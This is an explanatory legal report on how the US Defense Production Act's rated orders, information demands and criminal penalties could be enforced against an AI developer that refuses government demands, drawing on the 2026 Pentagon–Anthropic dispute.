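# Enforcement of the Defense Production Act: penalties, subpoenas and what an AI developer risks by refusing

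## What the government can demand and how it can enforce a demand

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is the main US statute under which the federal government can direct private industry for national defense. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other business, control how companies distribute scarce materials, and require companies to hand over information. Congress passed it in the first months of the Korean War and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had given the executive broad control over industry during the Second World War. The original Act went much further than the present one. Its seven titles included powers to requisition property, fix wages and prices, and force the settlement of some labor disputes (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Congress let four of the seven titles lapse in 1953.

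Three titles of the Act remain. Title I covers priorities and allocations. Title III expands production mostly through loans, purchases and other financial incentives, which a company can turn down. Title VII holds the general provisions, including the definitions, the power to gather information, the rules on court enforcement and the expiry date. The government can compel companies under Title I and under section 705, which is in Title VII.

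The legal definition of "national defense" has also expanded. It now includes preparing for and recovering from natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, and administrations have used the Act for purposes as different as producing missiles and delivering baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

### Orders under Title I

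Title I gives the President power to require priority, to compel acceptance and to allocate. In practice, a rated order combines the first two powers. It is a contract or purchase order with a priority rating, which the recipient must accept and perform ahead of unrated work. Compelled acceptance matters most to a company that objects to a particular government use of its product, because in ordinary procurement it could decline to bid.

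Rated orders are routine. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, cites a Government Accountability Office count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Most presumably went to defense suppliers that wanted the business, so the figure is poor evidence of how often the government has compelled an unwilling company.

Allocation orders, in which the government directs how companies distribute or use materials, services or facilities, are much rarer. An order can be a set-aside (the company reserves capacity for future rated orders), a directive (the company must take or avoid a specified action) or an allotment (a limit on how much of something may go to a given use). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the main rated-order system, disclosed in a February 2026 Federal Register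 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, that it had not issued an allocation order in over a decade.

After a presidential determination of July 30, 2026 on recoverable critical minerals, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered US sellers of tungsten scrap and of "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries, to sell all of it to US buyers for a year from August 27. A company can ask for relief, but according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026), the request does not pause the duty to comply. Customs officers may detain shipments while BIS reviews them. This lets BIS enforce the order without a prosecution, but it works only on goods crossing a border, and few demands on a software company would allow anything similar.

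The legal threshold for using Title I is low. The President may use it as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the statute. It also lists two further findings, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Section 101(b) requires these findings only for controls on the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, although the overview presents them as conditions on Title I generally. This is why the black mass order needed a presidential determination and an ordinary rated order does not.

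### Information demands under section 705

Section 705 authorizes the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. An information demand is any survey, report, subpoena or inspection that the government requires under Section 705.

To check whether a company has obeyed, BIS can issue an administrative subpoena, a demand for information or an inspection authorization as part of an audit or investigation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has parallel rules for its own orders. Under those rules, a subpoena can compel testimony under oath and the production of documents or objects. An inspection authorization requires a company to let officials interview its employees, read its records, including electronic ones, and examine its property. Companies must also keep records of transactions under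 the rated-order system for at least three years.

The government can also demand information from companies it does not suspect of disobedience. In an industrial base survey, it sends companies mandatory questionnaires to assess an industry. On November 16, 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. An AI developer could therefore face an information demand without having received a rated order, and an official who wanted to know about its models or computing capacity might well start with such a survey.

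BIS also reported in February 2026 that it had issued no administrative subpoena, demand for information or inspection authorization in over a decade. That statement concerns compliance work under the rated-order regulations, so it does not conflict with the existence of the surveys, which run under separate regulations.

### Who may issue a demand, and to whom

The Act gives nearly all of these powers to the President, who has delegated most of them. Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, divides the Title I powers by subject. Agriculture has food, Energy has all forms of energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation and Defense has water. Commerce has everything else, labelled "industrial resources", and exercises its powers through BIS, whose regulations form the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), part 700 of title 15 of the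 Code of Federal Regulations. The order does not assign computing services or AI models to any other department, so if Title I covers them at all, they would most naturally fall to Commerce, although DPAS excludes certain communications services that a separate executive order covers.

Commerce in turn authorizes other departments, which the regulations call Delegate Agencies, to put ratings on orders for approved programs. The Pentagon, the most important of these, does not have to ask BIS each time it places a rated order. Under the DPAS rules on special assistance, once an agency has authority to rate an order, Commerce generally does not have to do anything more.

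A company that holds a rated order must also use rated orders to buy what it needs to fill it, and its suppliers must do the same. In the regulations' example, a firm that receives a rated order for a navigation system must pass the same rating to its semiconductor supplier. An AI developer might therefore receive its first rated order from a defense contractor rather than from the government. A buyer need not pass on the rating for purchases below $125,000, or below half the government's simplified acquisition threshold if that is greater, as long as it can get timely delivery without the rating.

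The duties fall on any "person", which includes businesses and corporations as well as individuals. FEMA's parallel rules also forbid anyone to solicit or permit another person to commit a violation, or to conspire in one. On their face, those rules could cover an individual executive who tells staff to ignore an order.

### A rated order from receipt to delivery

A valid rated order has four elements. The first is a rating, such as DO-A1. The prefix (DO or DX) gives the level of priority, and the code after it identifies the program (A1 is defense aircraft). The second element is a specific delivery date; "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count. The third is the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders, and the fourth is a statement that the recipient must follow DPAS.

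A DO order takes precedence over all unrated work, and a DX order takes precedence over both DO orders and unrated work. A directive from Commerce overrides any order to the extent that its terms provide.

Once the order arrives, the clock starts.

| Event | What the recipient must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| DO order arrives | Accept or reject in writing, with reasons for any rejection | 15 working days |
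| DX order arrives | The same | 10 working days |
| Emergency order, hazard has already occurred | The same | As the order states, but at least 6 hours |
| Emergency order, hazard is imminent | The same | As the order states, but at least 12 hours |
| Company finds after accepting that it will be late | Notify the customer, give reasons and a new date | Immediately, with written confirmation within 1 working day of any oral notice |

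These figures come from the text of section 700.13 as of May 2025, which incorporates a July 2024 revision of DPAS. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) has the same 15 and 10 working days. Commerce changed part 700 again in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, so a company that has received an order should check the current wording before calculating its deadline.

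A company must accept a rated order unless DPAS permits it to reject the order. The permitted grounds are few, for example that the company does not supply the item. If the company cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject that date, but it must also offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can meet. It cannot reject the order because its schedule is full of commercial work, since the purpose of the rating is to displace such work. It also may not charge the rated customer more than it would for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms.

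Once a company accepts an order, it must schedule its operations, including its purchases, to deliver on time. It has to reschedule other customers' orders only as far as needed to meet the delivery date. If a DO order is due on June 3 and a DX order on July 15, and the company can meet both dates, it does not have to reschedule anything. If it cannot meet both, the DX order goes first. If the parts it needs will not arrive in time, the company must take them from its own inventory.

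If the customer amends a rated order in a way that significantly alters the supplier's production or delivery schedule, the amended order counts as a new rated order, and the period for accepting or rejecting it begins again. Agreed changes, and minor variations in design before production starts, do not have this effect. The rule could matter a good deal for software, because specifications change constantly. A developer could stretch the timetable for months by treating every revision as a new order, but the customer would reply that the revisions were minor.

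### When delay becomes a violation

Slow-walking means nominally complying while deliberately delaying or performing incompletely. DPAS has no rule that names it, but the steps above show when it breaks the rules.

Suppose the Pentagon sends an AI developer a DO order for a version of its model that will run on a classified network, with delivery at the end of June. If the order arrives on a Monday and there are no holidays in between, the company has until the Monday three weeks later to answer. The company commits a violation if it fails to answer by then or refuses without giving reasons.

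The company might instead reply that September is the earliest it can deliver. If that is true, DPAS requires that reply. If its engineers have told management that June is feasible, the reply is a disguised refusal, because the regulation allows a later date only if the company is unable to meet the one in the order. Internal documents would show which is the case, and section 705 allows the government to demand them.

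If the company accepts the June date but assigns two people to a job that needs twenty, then on a fair reading it breaches the duty to schedule operations in a timely manner well before the end of June, because that duty applies from acceptance. The breach would be hard to prove that early. The duty to report delay is easier to enforce. Lateness alone is weak evidence of a violation, but concealing it is much stronger evidence. A company that realizes in April that it will miss the date and says nothing until June has broken the rule, even if the delay had a good cause. A company that reports the same delay in April, with honest reasons and a new date, has probably complied.

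It is less clear how the government could enforce quality. The developer could deliver on time but hand over something that barely works. The obvious rule to invoke is the ban on discriminating against rated orders "in any manner", which works well enough when ordinary customers receive the same product and a court can compare the two. With a custom model, the court would have no such comparison, so the dispute would depend on the specifications in the contract, and the government would be wise to write them tightly.

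An unhappy customer can ask Commerce for special priorities assistance instead of going straight to court. BIS can then broker a letter of understanding that records what all the parties have agreed, or issue a directive. A directive requires a named company to take a specific action, which removes most of the ambiguity that would let it stall.

A written warning can also help prove that a violation was willful, as the Act's crimes require. Acting willfully broadly means knowingly breaching a legal duty. Under the FEMA rules, officials may notify a company of how it has failed to comply and what it must correct, and they may then treat a failure to correct as a willful violation. Those rules govern only FEMA's orders, and an agency's reading of "willful" would not bind a jury. The same reasoning applies more widely, though, because a company that can blame a first missed deadline on confusion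 will struggle to do so again after officials have told it in writing exactly what it did wrong.

### The three routes of enforcement

The government can prosecute a willful violation as a crime, punishable under the Act by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. It can subpoena records and testimony, and ask a court to compel a company that does not respond. It can also seek an injunction, a court order to stop a violation or to comply. Section 706 of the Act allows it to do so even when a person is only "about to engage" in a violation.

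All three go through the Justice Department. Section 706 puts all litigation under the Act and its regulations under "the supervision and control of the Attorney General". The Pentagon can place a rated order and BIS can issue a directive, but neither can take a company that refuses to court on its own authority. Government lawyers first have to decide whether the order would hold up in court. The strength of this check depends on how independent the Justice Department is of the White House at the time.

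### Whether the Act is in force

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, and most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, often for short periods. The last long extension expired on September 30, 2025, during a debate about the Act's scope, and the authorities lapsed for six weeks. On November 12, the President signed a funding law (described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025) that restored them until January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act then extended them to September 30, 2026.

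The stopgap funding law of September 2 extended the Defense Production Act again, so the Act did not lapse a second time at the end of September. Section 2004 of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, strikes "September 30, 2026" from the Act's expiry clause and inserts "December 11, 2026". The White House's announcement of the law, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), does not mention the Act.

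A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would also confine Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would be a real change for an AI developer, because the President can now issue these orders without a declared emergency. The bill had no Senate companion as of mid-August, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress sits in January.

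Another short extension looks more likely. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a Holland & Knight alert of October 29, listed another stopgap into early 2027 among the probable outcomes for the laws that expire on December 11. By November 17, after Democrats had won both chambers, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of the defense authorization bill, which could also carry an extension, as uncertain.

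If the Act lapses, agencies lose the power to issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Contracts already rated continue, because section 717(c) protects the performance of obligations that predate the lapse. Haynes Boone adds that agencies could arguably keep placing new rated orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating. Section 707, which does not expire, shields a company from damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later holds the order invalid. This protects a supplier from claims by customers whose orders were delayed because it filled the government's order first.

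Under section 706, the government can also start or continue a suit or prosecution after any authority in the Act ends, as long as the offense was committed before the termination date. A company that unlawfully refused an order on December 10 would still be liable if the authority expired on December 11. Section 705 lets the President obtain information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward, so investigators could keep collecting evidence.

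Sections 705 and 706 contain clauses about what happens after a lapse, but they are not among the few provisions that Congress exempted from the expiry date, so the clauses lapse too. A court would be unlikely to read them as having no effect. For penalties, the government could also rely on the general savings statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, which preserves liability under temporary laws after they expire.

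The harder case is a company that accepts a rated order before the Act lapses and stops performing during the lapse. The contract still binds under section 717(c), but the offense would occur after the termination date, which the wording of section 706 does not cover. Congress might later close the gap by renewing the Act retroactively. Neenan and Nicastro note that when Congress renewed the Act in August 1991, the new law took effect as of the day the old one had expired in October 1990. A retroactive renewal can restore contracts and civil duties, but the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws would be an obstacle to using it to punish a refusal that was not a crime at the time.

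## Four views of what refusal would cost an AI company

While the Act is in force, a company that willfully refuses a valid demand commits a crime. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much that should worry an AI developer. Most of their arguments come from two disputes. The first was over President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which relied on section 705 to require reports from developers of the most advanced AI models. The second was over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Act, probably Title I, against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, unless the company dropped contract terms that barred autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

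### The penalties are too small to matter

No commentator appears to have argued publicly that an AI company could absorb the penalty, but the Act's maximum fine of $10,000 offers some support for the idea. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The maximum fine is less than three cents for every $1 million of that value.

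The enforcement record also supports this view. Rated orders are routine, yet *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) found "a surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside foreign-investment reviews. Most of the leading cases date from the 1950s, and BIS went more than a decade without issuing a compliance subpoena. A company's lawyers could reasonably tell the board that the government rarely goes to court over the Act, that prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, and that the maximum fine is less than the legal fees for contesting it.

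The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Most suppliers welcome rated orders, so few disputes may just mean few refusals, and an AI developer that openly defied the Pentagon would be very different from the typical supplier. The argument also leaves out the prison term. A company could easily pay the fine, but the executive who signed the refusal could face a year in prison.

### Comply under protest and sue

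Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered how Anthropic might resist a formal order in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which would briefly block the government's order while a judge considered the case. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. Rozenshtein gave the Act's criminal penalties as the reason and credited the point to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. The same reasoning would also support advising a company to respond this way.

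The case for this course rests on uncertainty about who would win. *Anthropic and the Department of War*, by the AI blogger thezvi (2026), quotes Bullock, who thought that two exceptions in the DPAS rules might let Anthropic reject the order Hegseth seemed to have in mind, but that the argument "isn't a slam dunk". A company that refuses may have committed a crime if a court later upholds the order. If it complies and a court later strikes the order down, it has done some work it did not owe, and section 707 shields it from liability to the customers whose orders it delayed. Even a company that thought prosecution unlikely might therefore prefer to comply.

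The DPAS deadline for answering an ordinary rated order would also give a company time to go to court before it refused or delivered anything, but an emergency order would leave almost no time for this.

Compliance carries risks too. Baker reads section 707 as giving no protection against tort claims, such as a suit by someone the product injures. That could matter a great deal if the government wanted a model without its usual safety limits. Compliance may also be hard to reverse. A factory that fills an unlawful order for machine parts can catch up on its other work later, but an AI developer that hands over an unrestricted model cannot undo what the military does with it before a judge rules.

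thezvi argued that if Anthropic gave way, it would lose the trust of its employees and customers, and perhaps a very large fraction of the employees themselves. Filing a lawsuit the same day would soften their reaction, but probably only if the company won quickly. Complying under protest is therefore a good strategy mainly for a company that can get a restraining order before it has to deliver.

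### The threat does the work

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, discussed the allocation power five years before the Anthropic dispute, when the executive branch had hardly used it since the Korean War. He suggested that presidents may hesitate to invoke the power because its wording is so broad. But he argued that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation.

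Baker's example was the production of COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021. The Biden administration appeared to have achieved most of what it wanted by consulting companies and giving priority to certain contracts, so it did not need to invoke the broader allocation power. Baker approved of this "friendly" use of the Act, and concluded that public expectations about the law, and a willingness to use it, can matter as much as the authority itself.

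Rozenshtein applied Baker's sentence to a much less friendly situation. He wrote that Hegseth "doesn't need to win in court" as long as the threat is credible enough to change the company's behavior, and that the legal uncertainty "may itself be the point". Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, took a similar view in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). He expected the government to lose any lawsuit but thought it was counting on "a lot of forces" to make Anthropic give in first.

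A threat that would probably fail in court can still work because the company has more to lose than the government. If the company refuses and loses, its executives may face prosecution, and its customers and investors will have spent months not knowing what would happen. A government that lost would be roughly where it started, except that it could no longer benefit from uncertainty about what the Act allows. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official whom thezvi also quoted, was reasonably confident that using Title I against an AI developer would backfire and lead courts to limit the Act. An official who agreed with Ball would have good reason to keep mentioning the Act without ever using it.

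President Trump made a broader claim of this kind in September 2026, writing that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that his administration had stopped people in the industry from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the Act was among the powers he had in mind, although experts warned that nobody had tested such tools on frontier models. His claim is hard to check because pressure of this sort leaves no order or court file when it succeeds. The public record will therefore tend to understate how often it works.

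In the best-known case, mentioning the Act was evidently not enough to make Anthropic comply. Shortly before Hegseth's deadline, prediction-market traders put the chance of compliance at 14%, and the company did refuse. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk under procurement law, which the law firm Jones Walker called a "procurement blacklist". Anthropic had built its reputation on restricting dangerous uses, though, and a developer with less at stake might have signed. Jennifer Huddleston, in a post that the Cato Institute publicized, argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other firms what the government was willing to do to them.

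### Many demands go beyond the Act

An invalid order creates no legal duty, so in principle a company commits no crime by disobeying it. If many of the demands officials might make of AI companies are invalid, a company with a sound objection has much less to fear from the Act's penalties.

Critics first challenged the government's authority in response to Biden's order. To carry out the order, BIS proposed a rule in 2024 that would require developers planning very large training runs to notify it every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called this an "inappropriate use of emergency powers" and said the government was moving into areas where "it lacks clear authority". The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* likewise argued that powers under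 the Act should relate directly to national defense. President George H.W. Bush raised a similar concern when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, cautioning that peacetime use of section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" in the lives of business owners and workers.

The threat against Anthropic drew objections from a wider group. Dodge told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. He said that doing so seemed "very out of bounds" under the text. Huddleston said the executive branch had overstepped by making the threat. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who had also opposed Biden's use of the Act, accused both administrations of "an abuse of authority". Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the law so that officials could "extort American companies", as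 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported.

Some of this criticism would be little help to a company in court, because a use of the Act can be unwise but lawful. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute urged the administration not to use the Act against Anthropic, but he thought doing so would be technically legal and wanted Congress to change the law. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects to the "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under which presidents of both parties have used the Act. Congress did much of that expanding, so his objection supports amending the statute more than disobeying an order under it.

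The broad reading of the Act is most persuasive on information demands. Bullock (2024) wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that critics of Biden's order had legitimate concerns about executive power, but that their legal objections "were not legally sound". The Act does not limit section 705 to one-off surveys, and it is not confined to military production. Presidents of both parties used it to keep natural gas flowing to California in 2000 and 2001. Baker reached much the same conclusion in 2021, calling section 705 "clearly written" and the authority it gives "strong".

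The leading developers did not dispute the basic power either. Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly and to allow more time for answers. OpenAI asked for limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use the information. Their restraint is only modest evidence that the rule was lawful, because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and had little reason to sue. Trump repealed Biden's order at the start of his second term, before any court ruled on the question.

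The broad reading is less secure for Title I. Baker notes that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to think companies must accept even contracts for products they do not ordinarily make, but he thinks Congress should say so clearly if it wants such a duty. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government if it demands that Anthropic supply the existing Claude model without contractual restrictions. He considers a demand to retrain the model harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. Bullock, who was confident about section 705, said it was far from clear that the allocation power reached what Hegseth seemed to want. A developer therefore needs to know what the order requires, since knowing whether the Act is broad or narrow in general is of little help.

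### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, one of which is how large the penalty could be. General federal sentencing law sets maximum fines separate from the Act's own, and a refusal that lasts for months might count as one offense or as many. Even a much higher fine would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its size matters less to the company than to any executive whom prosecutors could charge personally.

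The views also differ on the chance of prosecution. Those who argue that the penalties are small take the scarcity of past prosecutions as a sign that the government does not want to bring these cases. Someone who favors complying under protest can agree that prosecutions have been rare and still advise a company against becoming the test case.

A court order may matter more than either. If a judge can order a company to perform and then fine it for every day it fails to, refusing could cost far more than the Act's $10,000 limit. A company that meant to ignore the criminal penalty would then have to decide whether to defy a judge too.

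Dodge and Thierer disagree with those who read the Act broadly about whether the demand is valid, and the answer will differ from one order to the next. A company that refuses before the question is settled and turns out to be wrong is in a much worse position than one that complied, sued and lost.

The last question is how much a developer would lose if the government retaliated by means other than the Act. Those who think the threat is what makes companies comply must assume these losses would be large, because the Act's own penalties would hardly frighten a large company. Being right about the Act also helps a developer least here. It could have a completely valid objection to a rated order, never be prosecuted, and still lose its government contracts and the customers who depend on them.

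## How large the criminal penalties can get

Two sections of the Act make disobedience a crime, each punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company could probably be fined more than that, because a general federal statute on fines allows up to $200,000 for an offense of this class, and far more if prosecutors prove that the offense caused someone a large financial gain or loss.

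### The two offenses

Section 103 enforces Title I. As worded in the U.S. Code, it applies to anyone who "willfully performs any act prohibited, or willfully fails to perform any act required" by that title or by a rule, regulation or order under it. Refusing to fill an order is therefore not the only crime. Willfully missing the DPAS deadline for a reply or willfully failing to report a delay carries the same maximum penalty.

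Section 705(c) uses almost the same words for information demands. It covers a company that willfully ignores a mandatory survey, refuses an inspection or fails to keep the records that the regulations require. The next subsection sets the same maximum for anyone who willfully discloses information that a company gave in confidence, such as an official who leaks a developer's survey answers. It does not apply if the President determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the interest of the national defense.

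Congress set the section 103 fine at $10,000 in September 1950 and has never changed it. The Consumer Price Index was about 24 then and about 325 at the end of 2025, so $10,000 in 1950 bought roughly what $133,000 buys now. The fine for refusing information started at $1,000. Congress raised it to $10,000 in October 1992, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. That increase more than made up for inflation since 1950, but prices have more than doubled since 1992.

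Because the maximum prison term is one year, both offenses are misdemeanors. A prosecutor can file charges without going to a grand jury, although the defendant still has a right to a jury trial. The general federal time limit for bringing charges is five years, so a company that unlawfully refused an order this month could face charges as late as December 2031, under a different president and attorney general.

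### Why the fine can exceed $10,000

Congress wrote the general fines statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, in the 1980s, when inflation had eaten away many of the fines in older laws. It applies to federal crimes across the whole U.S. Code, including those outside the criminal title. Under it, a judge may fine a convicted organization up to the greatest of three amounts:

- the fine in the statute that defines the crime, which here is $10,000
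- a fixed amount for that class of crime
- twice the gross gain that anyone made from the offense, or twice the gross loss it caused to someone other than the defendant

Federal law classifies a crime as a Class A misdemeanor if its maximum prison term is more than six months but no more than one year. The fixed maximum fine for that class is $200,000 for an organization and $100,000 for an individual. If the offense results in a death, these amounts rise to $500,000 and $250,000, but prosecutors would find it hard to show that a late software delivery caused a death.

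Under section 3571, Congress can exempt a crime from these higher limits only "by specific reference". Neither section 103 nor section 705(c) contains such a reference, so on the plain text the higher limits apply. FEMA's rule on penalties in the Code of Federal Regulations gives $10,000 as the maximum "provided by the Defense Production Act". That is accurate, but under section 3571 a company could be fined up to twenty times as much.

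A defendant would have one reasonable argument against this reading. Congress raised the section 705 fine to $10,000 in 1992, five years after section 3571 took its present form. If courts could already fine a company $200,000, that increase did nothing, and courts dislike reading an amendment as pointless. The Supreme Court also accepted in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that an earlier Congress cannot require a later one to use particular words to make an exception. But a court would still need clear signs that Congress wanted an exception, and a change in the amount alone is weak evidence. The argument is weaker still for section 103, where Congress left the fine unchanged. No court appears to have decided the point, but I expect most judges would apply the $200,000 limit.

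### A hypothetical refusal worth $50 million

Suppose a developer refuses a rated order for computing capacity and sells the capacity to a commercial customer instead. The refusal leaves it $50 million better off. The table shows the highest fine on a single count, using invented figures.

| Rule | Company | Individual officer |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's own fine | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fixed amount for a Class A misdemeanor | $200,000 | $100,000 |
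| Twice the gain | $100 million | $100 million |

The officer's figure in the last row is correct. The statute refers to the gain that "any person" derives, so in theory a judge could base an executive's fine on the company's profit. But the judge must also consider what the defendant can pay, and a nine-figure fine for an individual's misdemeanor is unlikely in practice.

Prosecutors would have to prove the $50 million to a jury rather than assert it at sentencing. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury had convicted a gas company of storing mercury without a permit, a crime with a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of violation. The verdict did not state how many days the violation lasted. The trial judge assumed it had lasted all 762 days in the indictment, which put the maximum at $38.1 million, and imposed a $6 million fine and a $12 million community service obligation.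 The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum fine. In the hypothetical case, the jury would have to agree on the amount of the gain and that it came from the refusal.

The amount would be hard to prove. A rated customer pays roughly what an ordinary customer would, so a developer that refuses the government gives up similar revenue. If the Pentagon would have paid $45 million for capacity that the developer sold for $50 million, the developer gained only $5 million by refusing. The statute also does not define "gross gain", so the two sides would argue over which costs to deduct. A judge may drop the gain-or-loss calculation if it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing, and a long accounting dispute over a misdemeanor may well do that.

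The calculation is even harder to apply when a developer refuses on principle, because a company that turns down a military contract over its intended use will usually lose money. Prosecutors could argue that the refusal kept customers who would otherwise have left, but they would have to quantify and prove that gain. They might use the government's loss instead, such as the extra cost of buying a substitute from a competitor. The defense could reply that the government is not a "person" for this purpose, since courts presume that the word excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise.

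The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits the penalty. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to take $357,144 from a traveler who had failed to report that he was carrying it out of the country. The Supreme Court held that this was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offense. A company would cite the case against a $100 million fine for a crime for which Congress set a $10,000 fine. The court would be less sympathetic if the company had refused the order purely for profit.

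The maximum fine for an AI developer is therefore much more likely to be $200,000, unless the developer has openly sold the government's priority to another customer. Even a $100 million fine would be less than 0.03% of Anthropic's February valuation.

A judge can also put a convicted company on probation for up to five years. The conditions might include a compliance program and regular reports to the court, and the judge can resentence the company if it violates them. A developer that expected more rated orders might find probation more burdensome than the fine.

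### One refusal or many

The Act has no daily fine like the one in *Southern Union*, so the number of counts depends on what makes up a single offense. The closest precedent, from the same period as the Act, is *United States v. Universal C.I.T. Credit Corp.* (1952). Prosecutors charged an employer with 32 counts of breaking wage-and-hour law by treating violations involving different workers or different weeks as separate crimes. The Supreme Court held that a single course of conduct was a single offense, even if it led to many underpayments.

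On that reasoning, a developer that decides once to refuse an order commits one offense, however many months it holds out. But each separate order creates its own duty and requires its own decision, so a developer that refused five orders could face five counts and fines totaling up to $1 million. Its lawyers might argue that it made one decision, to do no military work, and applied it five times. That argument is respectable under the 1952 case, but it weakens each time the company refuses a new order.

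Prosecutors could also charge different offenses from a single dispute. A company that refuses an order and then withholds its records about the refusal has broken both section 103 and section 705(c). An officer faces up to a year in prison on each count. Federal sentences imposed at the same time normally run together, but a judge can order the officer to serve them one after another.

### The bill that would raise the fines

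H.R. 7688, the five-year renewal now before Congress, would raise the Act's fines tenfold and leave the prison terms at one year. The Congressional Research Service describes the increase for information demands. The bill's reported text, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also raises the section 103 fine from $10,000 to $100,000. A separate bill from Representative Maxine Waters, the *DPA Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make the same increases.

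If section 3571 already applies, these increases would not change the maximum fine a court could impose, which is $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. The new $100,000 maximum would also be worth less than the original $10,000 was in 1950. The change would mainly affect executives who check only the Act for the penalty. It might help a defendant whose offense came before the change, who could argue that Congress would not have raised the fine to $100,000 if it had thought courts could already impose that much.

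H.R. 7688 would also narrow the offenses slightly by deleting "or appropriate" from the "necessary or appropriate" test for using Title I and section 705. A company could then argue that an order was useful but not necessary, so it had no duty to obey and committed no crime by refusing.

The increases could become law without a separate vote on H.R. 7688, because its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The defense bill that the House passed in July would renew the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. In the Senate, a July 14 vote to move toward debate on the bill failed, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends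 NDAA to Senate*. The September stopgap law changed only the Act's expiry date, so the fines in the Act are still $10,000.

### What "willfully" means

Prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful, and contesting that point is the most promising defense for a company with good lawyers. Courts interpret "willful" differently in different statutes. No appellate decision appears to have settled what it means in section 103 or section 705(c), so a judge would have to draw on other areas of law.

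The usual starting point for what "willfully" means is *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, filed off the serial numbers and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners. A jury convicted him of willfully dealing in firearms without a federal license. He argued that prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the licensing requirement. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because prosecutors only had to show that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

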